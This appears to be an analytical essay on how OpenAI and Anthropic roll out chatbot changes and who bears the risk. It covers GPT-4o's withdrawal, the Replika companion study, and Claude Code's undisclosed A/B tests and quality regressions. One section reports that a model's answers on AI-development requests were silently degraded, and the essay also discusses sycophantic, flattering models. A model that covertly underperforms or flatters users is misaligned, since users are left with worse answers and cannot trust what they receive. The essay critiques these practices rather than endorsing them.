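When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it acknowledged that it was still developing reliable ways to measure emotional dependency and mental distress. It later created two such tests and ran them on the version of the default model it had released on August 15. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), that version gave acceptable replies in 27 percent of the mental health cases and 51 percent of those involving emotional reliance. The version released on October 3 scored 93 and 98 percent. OpenAI had built the tests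 around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores don't reflect ordinary use. But because the tests came later, the company could not have known these results when it gave the August model to everyone.

OpenAI's promise to block launches is harder to judge. The company said it would treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests looked good. But it launched GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025 after finding a slight decline on emotional reliance in offline tests and uncertain signs of one among live users. The model still did better than the August version. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in two kinds of offline test. OpenAI launched it after seeing no increase in bad replies about self-harm in an online experiment.

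That decision resembles the one in April 2025 because reassuring results from live users again outweighed a warning from elsewhere. This time, however, OpenAI disclosed the disagreement, promised to investigate it, and looked at harmful replies as well as approval. In OpenAI's published scores, GPT-5.3 Instant also did better overall than GPT-5.1 Instant on tests of prohibited content, and it scored 99.2 percent on emotional reliance in simulated conversations, up from 95.2 percent for its immediate predecessor. A promise that a problem can block a launch doesn't mean that every decline must. But small A/B tests can miss rare harms, so "did not observe an increase" is weak reassurance, and OpenAI has not published the threshold at which it would stop a launch.

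OpenAI has reversed a change quickly when it was measuring the right thing. In June 2025, it withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected that its content filters were flagging more replies. The update was meant only to improve the length of replies. Users who received it still bore the risk, but OpenAI didn't have to wait for them to complain.

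OpenAI now announces many changes that it might once have left out. It described GPT-5.1 Instant as warmer, and its 2026 release notes include several adjustments to tone. Altman called one of them "Not a huge change," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). When OpenAI retuned an existing model, it published a separate safety report, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which included mental health tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use the model that way.

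OpenAI's release notes have gaps, though. OpenAI didn't explain the January 2026 cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time there until February 4, when it also disclosed a second cut made the day before. In May, it updated GPT-5.5 Instant with a note about style, readability and pacing. According to a statement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, the new version also improved on sycophancy, which the note left out. OpenAI had promised to describe known limitations when it announced such updates. It listed them for a June 2025 upgrade to ChatGPT's voice, but mentioned none in its notes on changes in tone in February, March and May 2026.

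OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo. The memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year, which OpenAI could meet by making the model more flattering.

Of OpenAI's promises, the opt-in alpha phase bears most directly on who takes the risk. The closest public evidence of one is a menu of "Alpha models" that appeared in ChatGPT in September 2025, apparently by mistake, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* (2025). The menu offered new versions of ChatGPT's agent, which carries out tasks for users, rather than a new personality. OpenAI may have run other alpha tests privately, and it had promised them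 only "in some cases." When it released the warmer GPT-5.1 that November, it started with paying users, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025). Those users had not volunteered to try a new personality first.

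## The withdrawal of GPT-4o: what free and paying users were offered

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice in August 2025 and restored it within a week, but only for paying users. When GPT-5.1 came out that November, subscribers received it first and could switch back to GPT-4o if they disliked it, while free users could not. The risk of a new personality depends partly on whether users can refuse it, and OpenAI made that option part of a paid subscription.

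### Six days in August 2025

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). This time, Free, Plus, Pro and Team users all began to receive the new model together, and OpenAI promised it to Enterprise and Education customers the following week, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Announces Launch of GPT-5 Model Across All Tiers* (2025).

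An account that received GPT-5 lost eight older models, including GPT-4o. Old conversations would open in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period, although developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. 9to5Mac (2025) reported that within ChatGPT, Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, were an exception and could still choose GPT-4o.

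Users complained throughout a question-and-answer session that Altman held on Reddit. On August 8, he replied that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, and would monitor their usage to decide how long to support it. On August 12, he announced that all paying users had it back by default and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it. Free users did not get it back. In January 2026, the menu for choosing a model was still available only to subscribers, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

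| Date | Free | Plus | Pro | Business (formerly Team), Enterprise and Edu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | GPT-5 arrives; GPT-4o stays available | GPT-5 arrives at once or about a week later |
| August 8–12, 2025 | No change | GPT-4o returns | GPT-4o stays | GPT-4o returns |
| February 13, 2026 | No change | GPT-4o ends | GPT-4o ends | GPT-4o ends, except in custom GPTs |
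| April 3, 2026 | No change | No change | No change | GPT-4o ends in custom GPTs |

A free user who subscribed to Plus in August to keep GPT-4o would have spent about $120 by the time OpenAI retired the model six months later.

Shortly before launching GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o, which subscribers could keep, sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. GPT-5 flattered people much less in the company's tests. Someone who considers GPT-4o dangerous may therefore think OpenAI treated free users better by taking it away. But OpenAI had not yet built its tests for emotional reliance and mental distress, and it has not published any measurement of how suddenly losing a familiar model affects people. Both groups faced some risk, but only subscribers could choose between the two models.

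### Two weeks' notice in 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models offered the warmth and customization people had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1 percent figure probably understates how many people wanted the model. OpenAI did not say how many users it was counting, but if it meant the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week the previous autumn, 0.1 percent is 800,000. The total also seems to include free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If, for example, one user in twenty paid, about 2 percent of those who could choose the model used it on a given day. OpenAI had said it would use demand to decide how long to keep GPT-4o, but it could measure demand only among people who paid.

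Fifteen days' notice is hard to reconcile with "plenty of notice." OpenAI had given about three months' notice for two GPT-5 models that it retired on the same day. It later gave 29 days for GPT-4.5, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Organizations had longer to adjust than individuals. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o in custom GPTs for another seven weeks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

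Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people tried to recreate the model themselves. But even customers with the money and skill to use the API could not get the GPT-4o that ChatGPT subscribers had just lost. Wu found that OpenAI removed the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" from the API on February 17 and that the newest fixed version still available there dated from November 2024.

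### What the protesters wanted

People who wanted GPT-4o back posted on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, made from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 13 percent described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27 percent described attachment to it as a companion. Many of the angriest posts were about losing the choice of model. One user wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." Lai concludes that taking away this choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest, although the study's statistics can show only that the two went together.

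Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42 percent wanted access to GPT-4o, and only 1 percent wanted compensation or another specific remedy. These percentages are provisional because GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts, and Wu has not finished checking its sorting against human judgment.

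*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protest as grief over an attachment rather than a rational assessment of what the newer models could do. This probably fits many of the posts, but someone who had built a creative business around GPT-4o's behavior also had a practical reason to object.

It also mattered that paying users were protesting, because free users could complain just as loudly but had no payments to stop. OpenAI says it brought GPT-4o back after feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users." *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that subscribers were canceling when the decision was made.

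### The 2023 change to Replika

The protests alone don't show that the change harmed anyone. Better evidence comes from Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion, often a friend or romantic partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject." Only subscribers had had access to the feature, but free users also reported that their companions' personalities had changed.

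For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Software labeled each post positive, negative or neutral and identified its main emotion. The researchers also searched for phrases linked to mental health problems, such as "I want to die."

| Measure | Before the update | After the update |
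| --- | --- | --- |
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The researchers found no similar shift toward negative posts in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023. Two of them read 100 posts that the software had labeled sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 60 blamed it on changes in Replika. So the software mislabeled many posts, but most of the sadness it found was about the update.

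Before-and-after comparisons can't rule out every other explanation, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some, chosen at random, read that their companion stayed the same, and the others read that it had become cold and rejected them. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn.

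| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

When the companion turned cold, the option to return reduced mourning by 12 points, but people still mourned far more than those whose companion had not changed. When nothing had changed, the option made people slightly more uneasy, perhaps because it led them to suspect a hidden difference. About three-quarters of participants had no subscription, so strong attachment is not limited to people who pay. These results are relevant to OpenAI's decision because OpenAI gave only subscribers the option to return.

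A technical improvement can also feel like a loss. In another experiment, with 302 people, average mourning was 14 points when nothing changed, 21 when only the companion's understanding of language improved, and 40 when its new abilities let it love hundreds of other users at once.

Seven weeks after the update, Replika's owner offered the original companions back to anyone who had joined before February 1. Erotic role play had always required a subscription, but the company based eligibility for the offer on when affected users had joined. Join date is a better guide to who was harmed than payment is, because only people who had known the old personality could miss it.

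### Evidence from ChatGPT, and its limits

De Freitas and his team later extended the research to the launch of GPT-5. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), an article in the *Harvard Gazette*, describes their study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the Replika and GPT-5 updates. The share of posts with negative sentiment rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forums and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forums. Users of both products described the chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else." Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20 percent on the Replika forums and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health.

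The 15 percent figure covers only posts about loss, on forums whose members are probably heavier users than most, so it doesn't mean that 15 percent of ChatGPT users suffered a mental health problem. People also post more when they are upset, so the share of negative posts can rise even if most users feel no worse. De Freitas notes that the study measures language and makes no clinical assessments. He suspects that the reactions came partly from users' own circumstances, such as having few offline friends, and partly from how companies design the apps.

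The word "grief" may also be too strong. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which found that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots but that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. Losing a relationship can still hurt someone badly, even if it does not meet a psychologist's definition of attachment.

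Random assignment would help separate the effects of a model's personality from the kind of people who choose it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,026 adults, chosen to resemble the UK population, to versions of a model that ranged from warm and relationship-seeking to cold and formal, and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks. But to measure the harm of a withdrawal, researchers would have to let people grow used to one personality and then take it away from a random half of them. The Reddit studies also can't show whether losing GPT-4o left people worse off in the long run, because someone who mourned it for a month might have been worse off after another year of flattery.

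The evidence supports planning for the loss. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied communities of people with AI companions and found that no platform had deliberately designed how such relationships should end. At a minimum, a company could warn people and let them finish what they were doing.

### Whether free users owe something in return

A company might argue that it is fair to ask free users to accept some untested changes in return for the service. They get something valuable for nothing, although every reply costs the company money, and they can leave at any time without losing a payment. Subscribers help cover the cost of running the service and keeping old models available, which can be high. Altman explained that OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 only to Pro users because "it costs a lot of GPUs."

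This argument has some merit. Free users may not be entitled to every model a company has ever made, and supporting an old one indefinitely could take money from improvements that would help more people. If a new version's expected harm is small, a free user may still be much better off with the service than without it.

But even if free users owe something for the service, it doesn't follow that they must accept untested behavior. They already give something back by seeing advertisements. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that ads may appear on the Free plan and on Go, the entry-level subscription, but not on the more expensive plans. OpenAI labels the ads and says it will ask users before personalizing them. It hasn't offered free users a comparable choice about untested behavior, such as one between trying new personalities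 early and seeing more ads, so they can't have agreed to that trade.

Leaving is also hard for someone who has spent a year learning how a particular model responds, because they can't take that familiarity elsewhere. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may find another company's free chatbot just as good. Of the #Keep4o posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28 percent cited the lack of an equivalent alternative. These posts came from the model's most devoted users, who have the most to lose, so the figure is weak evidence about free users in general. And leaving doesn't help someone whom the chatbot has already talked into a bad decision.

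Money also affects how well people recover from harm. Many free users are well off and don't need ChatGPT often enough to pay for it. Others can't afford a subscription, which costs $240 a year, and they will usually find it harder to pay for a therapist or recover from a bad business decision. If a company always gives untested changes to free users first, it will therefore expose many of the people least able to cope with the harm.

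The argument that free users owe something in return for the service would also have justified experimenting mainly on the poor ward patients described in the Belmont Report, who often received their care for free.

### Mutually beneficial exploitation

Philosophers such as Alan Wertheimer have argued that a deal can leave both sides better off and still be unfair, which they call mutually beneficial exploitation. Suppose a tow-truck driver finds a motorist stranded in a blizzard and demands $2,000 for a job that normally costs $200. The motorist agrees because she would otherwise freeze. Both gain, but the driver seems to have wronged her by using her lack of alternatives to charge an unfair price. Similarly, free users' benefiting from ChatGPT doesn't prove that its terms are fair.

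A defender can reply that the driver had no duty to stop, so it seems odd to say he acts worse by rescuing her at a high price than by driving past. Similarly, OpenAI could have offered no free service. But a company can take on duties by choosing to serve people. A restaurant doesn't have to give away meals, but if it does, it may not put old fish in them to find out whether the fish is still safe.

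The idea fits a company that tries risky personalities on free users and sells the improved version to subscribers. Free users might still gain overall, but they would bear a burden for other people's benefit because they had little bargaining power. Their position would be worse than the motorist's in one respect, because they may not know they are taking a risk, whereas she knows what the driver is charging her.

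It fits the withdrawal of GPT-4o less well. OpenAI gave GPT-5 to free users and subscribers at the same time, so it was not using free users to find faults for subscribers. It did let free users grow attached to GPT-4o and then charge them to keep it, which resembles exploitation. But it had also taken the model from Plus subscribers and restored it only after they protested, so the outcome looks more like a hasty correction than a plan to profit from users' attachment. OpenAI also charged the usual price for Plus.

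A company may reasonably charge for long-term access to an old model, because running it costs money. A fairer criticism is that OpenAI gave free users no advance warning, and gave those who already used GPT-4o no period of limited access. A warning costs almost nothing, and a few weeks of limited access would have cost far less than supporting the model for six months.

### When paying users go first

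In its major releases of 2025 and 2026, OpenAI usually gave free users new models at the same time as subscribers or later. This suggests that free users were not its preferred test subjects.

| Release | Who received it first | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Free, Plus, Pro and Team users | Enterprise and Education were due to follow a week later |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Paying users | Free users followed |
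| ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, on the web and mobile, July 2026 | Pro, Enterprise and Edu | Plus and Business were due within days; Free and Go were left out |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | A limited set of organizations | OpenAI planned wider access within days |
| GPT-6.1 Sol for work and coding, September 2026 | Pro | Other subscribers and organizations followed |
| GPT-6 in chat, October 2026 | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise | Free and Go were due to start a day later, with a different model |

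Companies have commercial reasons for this order. People pay more for a plan with earlier access to new abilities, and starting with fewer users reduces the strain on servers. But subscribers therefore often encounter a model's faults first, and paying does not exempt them from tests, as Anthropic's changes to Claude Code show.

Early access is usually a benefit when a product adds an ability that users can ignore, its mistakes are easy to notice, and users can go back. A Pro subscriber who tries a new agent on a low-stakes task, for example, risks little. Early access becomes a burden when a company changes the behavior of something people already rely on, when the harm is hard to see, as with flattery, or when users can't go back. The same release can be a benefit to a programmer who is delighted to get a more capable model early and a burden to a subscriber who finds that the new default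 no longer sounds like the one she confided in.

OpenAI's business customers treat some early access as a burden. ChatGPT Work was off by default for Enterprise and Edu workspaces during a two-week preview, and administrators could opt out before it turned on automatically. After GPT-5.5 became the standard model, these customers could also switch on some older models for a limited time, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Individual subscribers often pay to get changes sooner, and organizations also pay to delay them. Free users would have to switch to a paid plan to do either.

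Waiting for a new model protects free users only if the company learns something from the people who use it first. When GPT-6 reached the chat version of ChatGPT on October 7, 2026, subscribers received GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go users were to receive GPT-6 Luna starting the next day. A day is too short to discover most harms, and OpenAI could learn only a limited amount from subscribers' experience with Sol about how people would react to Luna.

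## Claude Code in 2026: tests and changes on people who pay

Anthropic's Claude Code reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs the result. Individuals can subscribe through the Pro and Max plans, and organizations through Team and Enterprise. Other customers pay for what they use through an API key, a code that identifies their account. Max can cost $200 a month. Between March and August 2026, people who paid for Claude or Claude Code were subject to an undisclosed experiment, three changes that made Claude Code worse, and hidden limits on a new model. There was also a dispute over whether they were getting the setting they had chosen.

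### A hidden test of shorter plans

In plan mode, Claude Code describes how it would carry out a task, and the user approves or rejects the plan before the program changes any files. In March, a developer who writes as ramoz noticed that these plans had shrunk to terse bullet points. *Anthropic, Do Not A/B Test My Workflow* (ramoz, 2026) explained that the system prompt now limited plans to 40 lines, prohibited a section on context, and told the model to cut prose first.

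An Anthropic engineer replied in a public discussion that this was an experiment on thousands of users and that ramoz was in the group with the strictest limit on plan length. The engineer was testing whether shorter plans would help people reach their usage limits less quickly without making the finished work worse. Early results showed little effect on how soon people reached their limits, so the engineer ended the test.

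*Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* reports that users received no notice and could not opt out. The article describes four variants and says the program recorded each plan's length and whether the user approved it. It infers that Anthropic was trying to speed up approvals, but the engineer gave a different purpose.

Approval would be a poor way to judge a plan. Someone may approve a shorter plan because it is clearer, or because it leaves out a step they would have objected to. Ratings misled OpenAI about GPT-4o in a similar way. Anthropic could learn more by checking how often people later undo work they approved.

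In other respects, the test fits Meyer's defense of experiments fairly well. The engineer had an open question, the answer might have benefited the people in the test, and the test ended when the idea didn't work. But Meyer excuses companies from asking for consent only when asking would spoil the results, and it is not obvious that asking would have spoiled them here. Anthropic could have told people that some plans would be shorter for a few weeks and let them decline. Some users who dislike short plans would have declined, which would have biased the comparison, but Anthropic could still have randomized the rest.

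ramoz also objected that users in a secret test can't work out why their tool has got worse. They may blame the model, an update or their own instructions, and spend time fixing something that isn't broken. Within weeks, many other Claude Code users had this problem for reasons that had nothing to do with an A/B test.

### Three changes that lowered quality

Users had been complaining since early March that Claude Code was getting worse. On April 23, Anthropic published a postmortem that traced the complaints to three changes. Each change affected different users at different times, so the decline looked broad and inconsistent, and Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish these complaints from the usual ones.

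The first change, on March 4, lowered the default effort from high to medium. Effort controls how long the model thinks and how thorough it tries to be. At high effort, the model sometimes thought so long that the program appeared frozen, and it used up people's usage limits faster. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and told people how to change the setting.

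Users disagree with Anthropic about how well it announced the change. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News as bcherny that the program had shown people a dialog that let them opt out. One user replied that he had not known about the change until output quality "nosedived," and that he had lost perhaps a day of work. Both accounts are plausible, because people in the middle of a task often dismiss a dialog without reading it.

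Anthropic then added reminders at startup and made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium effort. Some were probably happy with it, and others may never have connected the setting with the poorer results. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop app or Cowork, a related Anthropic product, could not change the default.

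The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. When someone resumed a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, so that resuming would take less computing. Instead it deleted that reasoning again at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made some people's usage limits run out faster than expected, because the program could no longer reuse text it had already processed. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

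The third change came on April 16, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7. The model tended to write at length, and Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling it to keep its text between actions to 25 words and its final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

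Anthropic did not publish how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores normally vary. If it ran many, one might have shown a 3 percent drop by chance. Removing the line was still sensible, since doing so had little downside and the company had no strong reason to keep it.

The three changes may not explain every complaint. Nolan describes an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, which found that the model had begun reading less of the surrounding code before editing files. That shift started in late February, before the first of the three changes. Cherny replied that Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's thinking in February, so saved transcripts would show less of it even if the model thought as much as before. This could explain a drop in visible thinking, but not why the model would read fewer files. Cherny also mentioned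 that the model had been setting the length of its own thinking since February 9, which the postmortem does not list among the causes.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained that the tool was sloppy even at maximum effort. The lower default effort setting can't explain that, but the memory bug might. The two faults would have looked much the same to a user.

### Who got high effort back first

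Anthropic wrote in the postmortem that it reversed the lower default on April 7. According to its changelog, however, that day's change covered only Team and Enterprise customers, API key users, and people using Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services. Pro and Max subscribers got high effort back about two weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026).

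| Change | Began | Ended for organizations and API-key users | Ended for Pro and Max subscribers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower default effort | March 4 | April 7 | April 20–24 |
| Memory bug | March 26 | April 10 | April 10 |
| Length limits in the prompt | April 16 | April 20 | April 20 |

The lower default effort level lasted nearly seven weeks for Max subscribers and about five for organizations on the Team plan. Individuals were still on medium effort when Anthropic added the length limits, while organizations had already gone back to high.

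Cherny had said that Anthropic would test high effort on Team and Enterprise customers so that they would benefit from longer thinking, even though it took more time and tokens (units of text). He did not explain why the test would start with them. One possible reason is that individual subscribers would have reached their usage limits sooner with high effort. Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was saving it at their expense. Anthropic denied that the lower default was related to limits on computing power, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

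Going first was an advantage here because Anthropic was testing a return to a setting that people had already used and liked. Individual subscribers could choose high effort themselves, but only if they knew the setting had changed and used a product that let them change it back.

### Why staff didn't find the faults

Anthropic tested all three changes before releasing them. The memory bug got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by the company's own staff. Engineers then needed more than a week to confirm its cause, partly because of two unrelated changes. One was an internal experiment with how the program queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

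Staff testing can protect customers only if staff use what customers will get. Anthropic has promised to have a larger share of its staff use the exact public build, which means they will share some of the risk with subscribers. They will run into the same faults at about the same time, and they can report them directly to the people who can fix them. Anthropic gave no figure for that share, so outsiders can't tell how much of the risk staff now carry.

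Anthropic can also find more faults without exposing anyone to them. When it asked its models to review the code that had introduced the memory bug, Opus 4.7 found the error when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is giving its review tool access to more of this code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model before every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

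Anthropic said it would use gradual rollouts and soak periods for any change that might make the model less intelligent. In a soak period, a company holds a release at one stage to see whether problems appear. If Anthropic had applied the length limits to only 1 percent of users during those four days in April, the other 99 percent would have avoided them. But the 1 percent would still have been paying customers using an inferior version, which is what ramoz objected to in March. Subscribers may therefore have to accept more tests if they want fewer accidents.

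A small rollout could also miss such a fault. A few hundred people are unlikely to notice a 3 percent drop in one kind of task, and their complaints would look like the ones Anthropic receives every week. Running more rollouts at once also makes faults harder to trace, as those two unrelated changes showed.

Anthropic can reduce these problems by telling users about a rollout, as it did in April when it gradually gave Windows users a new tool for running commands through PowerShell. It announced the rollout in the changelog and named a setting that let people opt in or out. Someone who had trouble with the tool could turn it off and see whether the trouble stopped. A similar setting for plan length would have addressed most of ramoz's complaint.

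### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction that users could not see being applied. If someone asked for help developing advanced language models, such as building training systems or designing chips to run the models, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective. It could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, or using a slightly retrained version. Fable 5's safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, by contrast, visibly handed the request to a different model.

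Anthropic publicly disclosed the limits in the model's 319-page system card, but no user could tell whether they had affected a particular answer. Willison (2026) noted the passage in *281 posts tagged “claude”* and wrote that he believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. They could still heavily burden a few customers. If nearly all the affected requests came from those organizations, and they used Claude about as much as other organizations did, Anthropic would be weakening Claude on at least 30 percent of their requests (0.03 divided by 0.1). The proportion would be lower if those organizations were unusually heavy users, as organizations that develop AI may well be.

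Anthropic had chosen this group deliberately. It did not want to help its models speed up their own development, and its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. A company can reasonably refuse requests that its terms forbid. But software that flags requests will sometimes flag the wrong ones. Someone studying training systems for legitimate reasons could have received poor code and relied on it, whereas an open refusal would have let them look for help elsewhere.

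After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic changed the policy. Willison reported the reversal little more than a day after his first post. The company apologized and told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Users would now see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, an older model, and API customers would receive a reason for the refusal. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop restricting such requests altogether.

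Anthropic said it hid the limits because people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time to build. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model sooner and with very few false alarms. This is an advantage, because a visible filter broad enough to resist probing may block more legitimate work.

The users who received weakened answers were the people best placed to report false alarms, but Anthropic had arranged for them not to know their answers were weakened. The company could still check samples of flagged requests, though it would often have to guess why someone had made them. Microsoft had a similar problem in India, where people who didn't know they were testing Sydney had no special way to report what it said. Anthropic also kept the safeguards secret partly so it could release the model sooner. Releasing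 it a few weeks later with visible safeguards would have delayed the benefits for everyone, but no one would have unknowingly received deliberately weakened answers.

### The number behind "high" effort

In August, a developer reported that Claude Code sent the model the number 10 when users selected "high" effort. Cherny had written in the spring that medium effort was 85. If both numbers were on the same scale, users who asked for high effort would have been getting very little.

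An Anthropic engineer replied that the number meant nothing by itself and that users were getting the effort they had chosen. This is plausible. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, published the month before, explains that the program sends the effort level to the model with the user's prompt, and that the model learned in training how to behave at each level. If so, the number is a label, and Anthropic could train a new model to treat 10 as high.

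Users can check this only roughly. In one example from Anthropic, the same prompt produced about seven times as many tokens at high effort as at a lower level. A user could run the same tasks at each setting and compare the token totals. If "high" were secretly low, the difference should largely disappear. But the model also adjusts its thinking to the difficulty of the task, so a moderate reduction would be hard to detect. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) makes the general point that a seller can change the quality of a hosted model with a control the buyer can't read, even without a fault or bad intent.

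The engineer also said that Anthropic sometimes tries out serving configurations, the settings it uses to run a model on its servers, in Claude Code before releasing them more widely. People who pay for Claude Code are therefore sometimes the first to receive a change that Anthropic may later make elsewhere.

There is a reasonable case for testing changes on programmers, who notice faults quickly and can often check the output by running it. Many also report problems well, and Anthropic said users' feedback and reproducible examples allowed it to find the faults behind the April complaints. But errors in their code can spread into software that other people rely on. Unlike volunteers for a preview, these users also have not agreed to receive changes first.

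### What version pinning can prevent

In the spring, Anthropic's API customers avoided all three faults if they called the model directly from their own software, because they write their own system prompts, choose the effort level and decide which earlier text to send back to the model. Developers who had built products with the Claude Agent SDK, which is based on the same components as Claude Code, were not protected. People who ran Claude Code itself with an API key were not protected either, since they were also on medium effort until April 7.

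API customers can also choose a model by version. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of technical documentation, lists both Opus 4.7, released in April, and Opus 5.5, released in September, so a company that tested its product with the older model could still use it that autumn. But a fixed model would not have helped with most of the Claude Code episodes, because Anthropic had changed the program around the model. The table shows which precautions would probably have worked, judging by where Anthropic made each change.

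| Change | Staying on an older model | Staying on an older version of Claude Code | Calling the model directly through the API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40-line plans | No | Only if it predated the test | Yes |
| Lower default effort | No | Yes | Yes |
| Memory bug | No | Yes | Yes |
| Length limits in the prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden limits in Fable 5 | Yes | No | No |
| New server settings | No | No | Until Anthropic extends them to the API |

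Individuals can stop Claude Code from updating itself, and those who install it with Homebrew, a tool for managing software, can choose between a stable release and the latest one. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave organizations stronger control by adding a setting that requires an approved range of Claude Code versions, so an administrator can test a version before employees receive it. Subscribers working alone have to test versions themselves or trust the stable release.

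Even then, the program's behavior may change while its version stays the same. Anthropic reportedly used GrowthBook, a service for running experiments, to assign people to the plan variants. A company can use such a service to switch on instructions already in the installed program.

A provider can also remove a model that users have pinned. On March 4, Anthropic removed Opus 4 and 4.1 from Claude Code for people who used Claude directly through Anthropic, and automatically moved users who had pinned those models to Opus 4.6. Those on the Max and Team plans also had their default effort lowered that day. For people who used Claude through the three cloud services, the default Opus model changed to 4.6 a week later, about a month after that model's launch.

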